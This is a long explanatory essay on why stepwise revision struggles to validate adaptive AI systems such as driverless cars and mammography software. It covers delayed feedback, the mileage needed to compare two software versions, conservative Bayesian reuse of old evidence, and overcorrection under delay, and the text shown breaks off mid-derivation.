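# Why incremental learning struggles to validate adaptive AI systems: delayed feedback, data filtering and disagreement over changes

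## What it means to validate a system by revising it in steps

Validation establishes that a system does what its users and the public need in real conditions, while verification checks that it meets its specification. If the specification of a driverless car requires it to stop within a set distance, engineers can verify that on a test track, but they need validation to establish whether people are safe with the car on their street. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, explains that engineers verify that they built the system correctly and validate that they built the right one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that validation should take place "in the most realistic environment achievable".

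Engineers traditionally did most of this work before release, on systems that changed little afterwards. An adaptive system's behaviour changes after release, either because it goes on learning by itself or because its developer updates it often. Driverless cars, some military drones and some software that reads medical scans are adaptive in this sense. Their developers commonly release a change, watch what happens, correct it and release again. This practice improves systems, but whether it can also establish that they are safe and fit for use is a separate and harder question.

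An organisation practises incremental learning when it improves and checks its system through successive small revisions. Machine-learning researchers use the phrase differently, for a model that updates itself on new data. They also call this continual learning, which is less ambiguous. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with ordinary practice, in which engineers train a model, check it on data they held back, and then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Under continual learning the weights keep changing after release. One known hazard is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one.

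Goodman and colleagues, who work at a US naval aviation centre, want software that can track activity on aircraft carrier decks, but they ran their experiments on a much simpler task, classifying images of rotated digits. A model trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees classified every test image correctly at rotations of 10 to 20 degrees, but 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining during operation made no significant difference when the rotation changed quickly. When it changed more slowly, retraining with rapid replacement of the old training data considerably extended the model's useful range. The system also kept one set of weights in reserve while another set learned. The learning set could replace the reserve only if it met safety and performance standards and, where the operators required it, a human supervisor approved.

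That gate works like a small version of a software company's release process. A developer who ships a new version every week and a model that adjusts itself every hour differ in who makes the change and whether anyone reviews it first. In both cases, the evaluator has to work out whether evidence about the old version still holds for the new one.

### The revision loop

An organisation revises a system in a cycle of five steps: change, release, observation, interpretation, and a decision on the next change. In an invented example, a company runs 500 driverless cars that brake hard when plastic bags blow across the road. Twice, a driver following one of the cars has run into it.

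Engineers first retrain the car's vision model on several thousand pictures of drifting bags, labelled as harmless. They then rerun their old tests to look for regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. They may also try shadow running, in which the new version processes live inputs from the road but does not control the car.

Then they release the new version to 50 cars and observe. Each car uploads a short recording whenever it brakes hard. These recordings are the company's field data, its records of how the system operates in real use. Over four weeks, hard stops in these cars fall by two thirds.

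Somebody now has to interpret the fall in hard stops, which may be due to the new model or to a month of calm weather. Hard stops are also a proxy measure, an early or easily collected measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, in this case injuries. The filter is a worse problem. A filter is any rule, model or person that decides which data to keep, label or pass on, and this one saves a recording only when a car brakes hard. If the new model mistakes a small white dog for a bag, the car does not brake, and the engineers get no recording. To catch the mistake, they would need ground truth, the confirmed outcome against which they can judge the system's output, so somebody would have to find out what was actually in the road.

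Finally, the company decides whether to extend the new version to all 500 cars, withdraw it, or change the model again. The feedback delay is the time between releasing a change and having usable evidence of its effect. It is four weeks for hard stops and possibly years for serious injuries. The company must also decide how much revalidation each new version needs, that is, how much of the earlier validation to repeat.

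### Why developers rely on it

The obvious alternative to revising a system in steps is to write down everything it must do and test all of it before release, but even writing the requirements is difficult. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool while avoiding objects in its workspace. Detailed requirements either contradict each other (the arm shall not contact objects; the arm shall grasp the tool) or list forbidden objects without covering everything that might turn up, while a general requirement leaves the designer guessing. Machine learning makes this worse because the training examples serve as the specification. Nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser reading, so such a specification is always incomplete, as the National Academies point out. A system can therefore pass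 verification in full and still fail the people who depend on it.

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers can comprehensively test a complex system only if they can describe the range of conditions in which it will operate, interpolate between the points they tested, and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no predictive theory to justify those inferences, and small changes in input can produce unpredictable behaviour. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

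The National Academies reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Many safety-critical systems operate in what the report calls open worlds, where they will encounter new kinds of objects even under the conditions they were designed for. Engineers can build a novelty detector and test it on unfamiliar objects left out of the training data. But the resulting error rate is informative only if those objects resemble the new ones the system will encounter, and no one can check that before deployment. This seems to be the strongest argument for learning in the field, because that assumption can only be tested there.

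Even a perfect test of an adaptive system would go out of date, because its results describe the system only at the time of testing. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, but it would affect how the vehicle handles all other brown ground. Frequent updates from the developer have much the same effect. According to the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, an evaluation must therefore now apply beyond the versions of the model that were tested.

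All three documents recommend that testing continue after release. The National Academies describe an "outer loop" in which developers detect a novelty, collect data on it and retrain the system, which they treat as a requirement for open worlds. If a new type of vehicle appears on the roads, the developer has to gather training data and separate verification data for it, retrain the perception software, and adjust the software that plans the car's path. The Department of Defense wants testing to run as a continuum from the earliest research to operations in the field, with monitoring of fielded systems and "red teams" that deliberately try to make them fail. One reason it gives is that many of the most serious failures are so rare that a test programme of ordinary length is unlikely to reveal them. Its guidebook on AI-enabled systems adds that programmes must therefore keep and fund test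 teams and facilities that they would once have wound down after delivery.

These arguments show that testing before release is insufficient, but not that adding tests after release would make it sufficient. The department, though enthusiastic about the method, warns that continuous testing gets harder as systems grow, that contracts and current policy do not always support it, and that hopes of merging developer tests, government tests and operator training into one process "may be optimistic". Testers must also keep pace with systems that may update weekly or even daily, while keeping their conclusions credible. The guidebook's chapter on continuous testing lists benefits such as safety assurance and user trust but gives no measurements of them.

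### The older case for small steps

The idea of proceeding cautiously by small corrections is much older than machine learning. Its classic statement is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom defended government officials' practice of comparing only a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, although in theory they ought to compare every possible policy against every relevant value. He argued that officials who work this way can learn from earlier small steps about the likely results of the next one, don't have to make predictions that go beyond existing knowledge, and can often correct mistakes fairly quickly.

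A developer who changes one thing per release is relying on Lindblom's reasoning, which assumes that a small change has a small effect. This is usually a fair assumption for a modest adjustment to a tax rate, but it is much less safe for a neural network, where retraining on a few thousand pictures of plastic bags can change how the network responds to objects that appear in none of them. In the extreme case, known as catastrophic forgetting, the network loses much of what it had learned before.

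Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, applied the argument to technological risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed requiring a guarantee that a new thing will do no harm before anyone may try it, a policy he called "trial without error". He argued that this policy leads to deaths as well as inconvenience, because people discover many dangers and many remedies only through use. He preferred resilience, the capacity to recover from surprises, to anticipation when dangers are hard to predict, but accepted that anticipation makes sense for well-understood dangers.

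Analysis before deployment can find more problems than engineers expect. The Department of Defense recounts a case, reported by Ryan Bowers and John Thomas in 2023, of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the flight tests, a team of experts carried out a further hazard analysis, examining how each control action, or its absence, could lead to a loss. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Wildavsky's argument for trial and error does not support leaving problems to be discovered in the field when analysis would have found them.

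David Collingridge gave a practical account of when trial and error works. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. He advised favoring decisions that can be corrected, meaning that the people in charge can discover an error quickly, the error does little damage while it lasts, and they can reverse the decision quickly and cheaply.

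Software seems to do well on the last of these conditions, because a company can restore last week's version in hours, which nobody could do with a dam. But restoring the old version does not undo a collision. Feedback is also quick for some faults and very slow for others. Needless braking shows up within days and mostly just makes passengers less comfortable, whereas a rare failure to detect a pedestrian may take years to appear and may kill someone when it does. The same car, with the same engineers and weekly release, can meet Collingridge's conditions for one fault and fail them for the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether driverless cars as a class are suited to stepwise revision.

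### Validation that never finishes

If neither testing before release nor observation afterwards can validate a system conclusively, one response is to stop expecting conclusive validation. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, takes this position in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He observes that standard verification and validation measure a machine against set standards and presume that the results reasonably predict its later performance. After acceptance, most organisations hand the machine to other departments, which check that wear or poor maintenance has not eroded its abilities. This approach suits a truck, but not a machine that evolves and meets situations its testers did not foresee.

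Danzig's alternative model is the supervision of junior officials and soldiers. Like adaptive machines, they are opaque to their superiors and change as they gain experience. Organisations train, test and certify them before giving them any responsibility, and Danzig wants the same for machines. But the most important decisions come afterwards, through probation, audit, and then promotion or removal. For machines, this means that "validation should never be complete". Overseers should delegate power only conditionally, continuously review records of the machine's activity, and widen or withdraw its authority based on experience.

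The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach called task-based certification, modeled on the graded qualifications of human operators. Testers certify a system for particular tasks in limited operations, add tasks as it matures, and withhold certification where it has not proved trustworthy. For a driverless car, the sequence might be dry suburban roads by day, then the same roads at night, then snow. The department acknowledges that judging performance on complex tasks can be subjective, and that the scheme assumes the system will improve.

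The comparison with officials is imperfect, though, because a clerk with five good years behind her remains the same person, while a car with new software is a different driver. The car's good record belongs to the earlier version. A faulty update also affects every vehicle that receives it at once, whereas a clerk's bad habit affects one office. Danzig concedes that armed services built their systems for managing people over decades, in some respects centuries, and that the equivalent for machines has to come much sooner. His argument holds up well as a rule against granting an evolving machine permanent authority, but it provides less guidance on which experience should count towards extending that authority.

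### What the evidence has to do

Once a system's authority depends on experience, the record of that experience has to provide much of the evidence that testing before release used to provide. That evidence must apply to the version now in use. Repeating every test after every update would ensure this, but few developers have the resources to do so, so they need a defensible way to decide which old evidence still applies.

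*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers maintain a continuous assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. Developers would update the case as field experience strengthens, challenges or invalidates the claims. An update that preserves a component's contract (its stated assumptions about inputs and promises about outputs) might need only local rechecking. A change in how the system represents the world to its planning software could undermine several claims at once. A shift in operating conditions might leave the system safe but invalidate the measurements that engineers used to set an alarm threshold. Zheng and colleagues present the rules for sorting such cases as a research problem, so developers who revise systems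 today rely largely on judgement.

The evidence must also include the system's unnoticed mistakes, which are the hardest to find. Goodman and colleagues could not directly measure their model's accuracy on live data because incoming images don't come with correct answers. They used confidence scores and similar signals as a proxy, after checking in experiments that these signals correlated with accuracy. An operator in the field has to trust that the correlation still holds, though changed conditions may have weakened it.

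Evidence also has to arrive before the next release, because evidence that arrives later describes a system that has already changed. The record has to separate the effect of the change from the effects of weather, traffic and everything else that was different that month. The people who read the record need some agreement, preferably in advance, on what result would count as failure. The National Academies recommend that a team separate from the engineers who build the system handle verification and validation and draw up its own data requirements. In the plastic-bag case, such a team might have asked for recordings of the moments when the cars did not brake.

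## How much operating experience one change needs

The company in the plastic-bag example released its new version to 50 cars for four weeks. If each car drives 200 miles a day, the trial covers 280,000 miles. Suppose the old version has one injury crash per million miles. An equally safe new version would then have a 76% chance of finishing the trial without an injury crash, and a version twice as dangerous would still have a 57% chance. The company therefore learns very little from a month without injuries. Its engineers can count hundreds of hard stops, but the injuries they want to prevent are too rare to measure in a trial of this size.

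### What a clean record proves

A clean record puts some limit on how dangerous a system can be. Suppose serious failures occur independently of each other at a constant average rate of r per mile. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is ln 20, or about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, a fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and this way of estimating it the rule of three. For the 280,000-mile trial, the bound is nearly 11 injury crashes per million miles, more than ten times the old version's rate.

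The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

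Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would cover the required 275 million miles in under a year and a half. But the calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout, and few developers would freeze their software for that long. It also assumes no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Even with no deaths, the result would only support a claim about how the cars compare with human drivers, whereas a developer who revises the software wants to know whether the new version is safer than the old one.

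### Comparing two versions

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles measure a vehicle against a fixed human death rate. Someone judging a revision has two uncertain rates to compare, r₁ for the old version and r₂ for the new one. If each version drives n miles, chance alone makes the gap between the measured rates vary with a standard deviation of √((r₁ + r₂)/n). By convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations, which would happen only 5% of the time if the versions were equally safe. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gap must be 0.84 standard deviations larger still. Rearranging gives the miles that each version needs:

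n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

If an old version has one injury crash per million miles and a change cuts the rate by 20%, to 0.8, the formula gives 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 353 million miles for each version. Over that distance, the old version would have about 353 injury crashes and the new one about 282. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that both versions drive the same roads in the same weather, that no other release overlaps with them, and that analysts check the result only once.

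The amount of operating experience needed depends heavily on the size of the effect, because the formula squares the gap between the rates. The table starts from the same rate of one injury crash per million miles, and its last column assumes a fleet that drives as much as Waymo's, with half the cars on each version.

| Cut in injury crashes | Miles for each version | Time at 50 million fleet miles a quarter |
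|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 billion | 61 years |
| 10% | 1.5 billion | 15 years |
| 20% | 353 million | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 47 million | 6 months |
| 80% | 15 million | under 2 months |

(The bottom row is rough, because the new version would have only about three crashes and the formula works best with larger counts.)

Most single revisions probably belong near the top of the table. If needless braking causes 5% of a fleet's injury crashes, a fix for braking at plastic bags would cut injury crashes by only 5% even if it stopped all other needless braking too. The company would need six billion miles on each version to detect that reduction in its injury figures.

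Large regressions are easier to catch. If a new version doubles the injury rate, about 24 million miles on each version should reveal it. The same fleet would cover those miles in roughly three months, but by then the new version would have caused about two dozen extra injury crashes. No developer would knowingly allow that, which is one reason developers end trials based on proxy measures such as hard stops.

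As a system gets safer, the miles needed to detect an improvement rise in inverse proportion to its failure rate. A developer who halves the rate of injury crashes must therefore drive twice as far to detect the next 20% improvement.

### What Waymo's total shows

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

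Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide. With rates of 3.77 and 0.67, the two-version formula gives a required distance of less than four million miles. Outside research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). There is strong evidence that the fleet has injured people less often than ordinary drivers on these streets.

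But Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles on many software versions. Suppose the newest version has driven 10 million of them and has doubled the injury rate, from 0.67 to 1.34. The rate for the whole fleet would rise only to 0.69, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. In the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that because the software and vehicles keep changing, the technology may now differ from what it was when the cars drove many of those miles.

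Waymo acknowledges that it pools miles from different software releases. It says that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that safety researchers routinely group several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent driving dominates the total because the fleet has grown. The total was 127 million miles in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so more than half of the miles do date from the following nine months, but that is still a long time for software that Waymo updates often.

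Waymo says that it evaluates each candidate against acceptance criteria before release, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works. It does not present the total as clearance for a new release. This seems right, because a long run of good results from many versions is evidence about the organisation that produced them. It makes the next version more likely to be good, but it can't be used to identify a version that is worse.

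The published figures also imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, or roughly 0.01 per million miles. At that rate, detecting a further 20% improvement would take about 35 billion miles on each version, or more than three centuries of driving for the present fleet. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers on deaths alone.

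The comparison leaves out some kinds of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that the human benchmark excludes freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on November 5. The state also cited a separate incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to Sataua, similar incidents in May had already led to corrective actions, and the cars had gradually returned to freeways from late July. The company said there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would have missed the problem. Three entries into one closure were enough to show that the corrections had not fully worked, but confirming that a fault is fixed takes a long stretch of driving in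 which it could have recurred and didn't.

### Whether an update resets the evidence to zero

If pooled miles cannot show that the newest version is safe, a strict assessor might discard them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, likewise accepts experience in use only from an identical system under identical conditions.

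How much this rule slows validation depends on the outcome being measured. If a fleet of Waymo's size received new software every week and its developer restarted the count each time, the fleet would drive almost four million miles between updates. Over that distance, human drivers in the same areas would have about 14 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their present rate, about three. One week would usually be enough to show that a version injures people less often than the average driver. But human drivers would average less than one serious-injury crash over the same distance, so a developer who restarted the count every week could go on for decades without learning anything useful about serious injuries.

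The rule is also implausible as an account of what people know. Taken literally, it means that a company with 271 million miles of experience knows no more about its next release than a newcomer would. Salako and colleagues think it fair to object that the standard's restriction is "too Draconian". They accept that once a system changes, its operating experience no longer comes from a single random process, as the rule of three requires, and that even a small change can drastically reduce reliability. But such drops are rare, so they argue that the old evidence becomes only somewhat less relevant, though it is hard to say by how much.

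### Letting earlier experience count

One way to work this out is conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed for safety-critical systems. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives her probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it as data arrive. Hardly anyone can justify a prior in that much detail. In the conservative method she states only what she can defend, for example that she is 80% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). She then finds the prior that fits this statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion, and reports that conclusion.

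Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the method to a system that replaces an older one. The assessor also supplies c, her confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old. If the old version's failure probability is known to be p, the new version's expected failure probability before any testing is at most 1 − c(1 − p).

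Let the old version fail on 1 demand in 10,000, and let c be 99%. The formula gives about 1 in 99. The remaining 1% of doubt swamps the old version's excellent record, because nobody has yet ruled out that the new version fails every time. A little testing changes this dramatically. If the new version handles 100 representative demands without failing, the worst-case figure improves to about 1 in 7,300, and after 1,000 demands to about 1 in 9,600. Had the assessor relied on those 1,000 demands alone, the rule of three would have given her an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. (That is a bound and not an average, so the comparison is only approximate.)

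The old record counts for less when she can justify less confidence that the new version is no worse, though the relationship is not simply proportional. After the same 1,000 successes, the worst-case figure is about 1 in 7,200 if she began with 90% confidence and 1 in 2,600 if she began with 50%.

Real assessments are harder than this example. No assessor knows the old failure rate exactly, and the tests must be independent of each other and typical of real use. Also, 1,000 successes are good evidence against a disastrous regression but poor evidence against a slight one. A version that fails on 2 demands in 10,000, twice as often as its predecessor, would still pass all 1,000 tests 82% of the time. The method therefore lets old evidence support a claim that the new version is about as reliable as before, but, as in any comparison of two versions, a small regression is very hard to detect.

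Old experience can also lose value when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work through an invented case in which a driverless car moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter total and 9% of the summer total, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free summer situations, and with no winter evidence, an assessor can be 84% confident that the car fails in at most 1 summer situation in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that confidence to about 90%, the same increase that roughly 120 more failure-free summer situations would give.

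That is an exchange rate of about eight to one, and it gets worse as winter experience accumulates. The assumptions also set a ceiling that no amount of winter driving can raise. Only the season changes in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so the rate should not be applied to a new release.

### Where the confidence must come from

These calculations depend on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. That confidence has to come from knowledge of the change and of the process that produced it, because miles driven on the old version, however many, contain no information about what the engineers changed.

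Salako and colleagues give several possible grounds for confidence in a new version. If engineers remove known defects and change nothing else, the new version will probably be better. The remaining doubt should reflect how often fixes have made things worse in similar circumstances, including the system's complexity and how the organisation approves changes. The case is stronger when engineers add an independent monitor that can trigger a safety action, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would also have failed.

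Both arguments are weaker for a driverless car. Retraining a neural network changes more than the behavior it was meant to fix. An extra monitor works well in a nuclear plant because shutting down is usually safe there. On a road, the safety action is often hard braking, which in the plastic-bag example led to the company's cars being hit from behind.

An organisation's history of updates is a more promising source, but it takes a long time to build. The rule of three applies to releases as well as to miles. If 100 comparable updates in a row have made nothing worse, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a harmful update is about 3%. To justify the 99% confidence in the example above, a developer would need about 300 such updates, or nearly six years of weekly releases. The developer would also have to know that none of the 300 had made the system worse, but it couldn't rule out a small rise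 in serious injuries, for the same reason that it can't judge the latest release quickly. The history can therefore justify little more than confidence that updates rarely cause large regressions.

Testing before release has to supply the rest of the evidence. Rerunning old cases, shadow running and simulation can all help, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) argues that an assessor's prior confidence should draw on evidence from development and verification. The paper's version of the method also accepts records that contain a few failures, which matters for cars because some failures are expected.

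A developer can deploy a change in stages so that few people are exposed while the evidence is weakest. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed this approach, called confidence bootstrapping, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it. At each stage, the developer calculates a conservative probability of getting through the next limited period of operation without a failure. Safe operation then justifies a larger deployment, but the first cars still carry a risk that nobody has measured.

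### Verifying again after every update

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard for updates in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. They want developers to prove that the overall failure rate of a driverless car or robot is below a set threshold, and to lower that threshold over time. They consider it impractical to prove that the system is safe in every possible situation. Developers would first prove mathematically that it is safe in some well-understood set of situations, and then test a sample of the remaining ones in simulation. They would add three allowances for error to the failure rate measured in simulation: one for the limited number of runs, one for differences between the simulated and real vehicle, and one for differences between the simulated and real surroundings. The total must stay below the threshold.

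An update can make the allowance for the vehicle very large, because the simulation still represents the old software. Like the strict assessor, He and colleagues therefore require developers to verify the system again after each update, but they expect most of the new evidence to come from computers rather than roads.

To keep up with frequent releases, they suggest speeding up the work with techniques such as importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct the results for the difference. Suppose a child runs into the road on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits the child on 1% of those trips, so there is one failure per million trips. Estimating that rate to within about 20% takes roughly 96 failures, and so 96 million ordinary simulated trips. If the engineers simulate only trips on which a child runs out, they need about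 9,600. They then divide the resulting failure rate by 10,000 to get the rate across all trips.

The saving in this example is ten-thousandfold, but it depends on knowing where the failures are. If the new version has also begun to misjudge parked lorries, engineers who simulate only running children won't find out. The risk is greater after an update, because they are likely to choose dangerous situations based on the previous version's mistakes. They can reduce it by continuing to sample ordinary trips, though this gives up some of the saving. Importance sampling also reduces only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of runs. If the simulated child is easier for the car's sensors to detect than a real one, or runs out less often than real children, the estimate will be wrong, and extra runs will make it more precise without correcting it.

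The proposal and conservative Bayesian inference could work together. Running a new simulation for each release and checking it against real driving could plausibly give an assessor confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor could then give some weight to the old version's miles. This is still mostly a plan, and He and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has yet put an effective solution for updates into practice.

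## What delay does to the revision loop

Feedback delay has five parts. Exposure is the wait until the new version meets a situation that the change affects. Occurrence is the time from that situation to the harm. Detection is the time until somebody notices the harm, and reporting is the time until the news reaches the people who judge the system. Confirmation is the time they need to establish what happened and whether the system was at fault. A developer who plans a trial in miles assumes that every injury crash reaches the company's records as soon as it happens, which leaves out the time needed for detection and reporting.

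The longest part of the delay depends on how the system is used. If a car mistakes a small white dog for a plastic bag, the collision follows within seconds, but the fleet may drive for months before it meets such a dog. A bank's loan-approval software handles thousands of applications in its first week, but the bank can't know which approvals were mistakes until borrowers stop paying. Banks commonly count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue, so even a borrower who never pays anything isn't confirmed as a default for about four months. A borrower who stops paying after losing a job in the third year of the loan isn't counted until then.

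### Delays in practice

US rules limit only how long companies can take to report a crash after learning of it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, generally requires companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance technology within one or five days of receiving notice, according to Claims Journal (2025). The rule therefore does not speed up detection.

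Companies don't always meet even this limit. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that it had identified numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency opened an inquiry into the cause and extent of the delays (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). If a developer releases new software every two weeks, a crash report that reaches the regulator three months late describes a version that is already six releases old.

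Breast-cancer screening has much longer delays. If software gives a low score to a mammogram that contains a cancer and the radiologists miss it too, nobody knows until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Doctors call a cancer that surfaces between two screenings an interval cancer. To find such cases, *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* looked for diagnoses in the two years after a negative mammogram.

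Confirming that a woman did not have cancer can take even longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* examined mammograms that software had scored as high-risk but in which radiologists had seen nothing wrong. The study counted the women as cancer-free only after two more negative screenings, with up to six years of follow-up. An interval cancer also does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because it may have grown after the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms in 119 such cases. The radiologists found no visible signs of cancer in 82 of the cases.

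Some software companies get evidence within hours. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reported in September 2025 that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so a new version gets heavy use almost immediately. Programmers accept or ignore each suggestion within seconds, and the editor records their choice automatically.

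Cursor has a technical reason to update its model quickly. Its training method requires data from the version it is about to adjust, so each update makes the previous data out of date. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite it as a success in arguing that many deployed systems should never stop learning. But Cursor's two-hour cycle depends on judging suggestions by whether users accept them with a key press. An accepted suggestion may contain a bug that nobody finds for months, and the cycle does not shorten that delay.

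### Revisions that overlap

Suppose that the effects of a change take 12 weeks to see and that a company releases a revision every two weeks, starting at week 0. Six revisions will be live by week 10, two weeks before the company can judge the first. If the first turns out to be harmful, restoring the version before it would also remove the other five changes, some of which may have fixed dangerous faults. The engineers could instead remove only the harmful change, but no car would have driven with the resulting combination. They would also have to work out which of the six changes had caused the harm.

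The number of unjudged revisions is the feedback delay divided by the time between releases. The table assumes a 12-week delay and a 3% chance that any one update is seriously harmful, independent of the others. Even after 100 harmless updates in a row, the chance could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

| Time between releases | Revisions live before the first can be judged | Chance that at least one is harmful |
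|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1 | 3% |
| 4 weeks | 3 | 9% |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 17% |
| 1 week | 12 | 31% |
| 2 days | 42 | 72% |

Medical software has the same problem on a longer timescale. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to either software-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the trial had three planned analyses. The first covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The results on interval cancers came later, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that their rate was 12% lower with the software, which was also not statistically significant.

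The trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* has since compared that version with version 2.1. The trial's evidence on interval cancers, which took the longest to collect, is therefore about software that already has a newer version.

### Why strong corrections overshoot

Engineers who act on old evidence may also correct the same fault several times. Imagine a setting that controls how readily a fleet's cars brake for small objects. Let x be the distance between the setting and its best value, positive if the cars brake too readily and negative if they brake too little. At each release, the engineers correct a fraction k of the error in their latest evidence, which describes the cars as they were d releases ago:

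x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d)

With no delay, k = 1 removes the error in one step, and any positive k below 2 removes it eventually. With a delay, the error dies away only if

k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d+1))

This limit is 1 when the evidence is one release old. It falls to about 0.24 when the evidence is six releases old, which happens with a 12-week delay and a release every two weeks, and to 0.13 when the evidence is twelve releases old.

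Suppose the setting starts 10 points too high and the engineers correct half of the error they see, so k = 0.5. The first two releases each lower it by 5 points, which makes it right. But the evidence still describes cars from before either change and shows an error of 10, so the engineers keep lowering the setting. After six more releases, it is 27.5 points too low. The cars now brake too little, and the error is nearly three times as large as the original one. When the evidence finally shows this, the engineers overcorrect in the other direction, and the swings grow.

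With k = 0.1, the setting takes 11 releases, or 22 weeks, to reach its best value. It then overshoots by only 1.6 points before settling. Cars therefore keep braking needlessly for months, which a stronger correction would have prevented if the evidence had been fresh.

The limit comes from the borderline case, in which the setting swings forever without the swings growing or shrinking. Substituting x(t) = cos(ωt) into the equation gives

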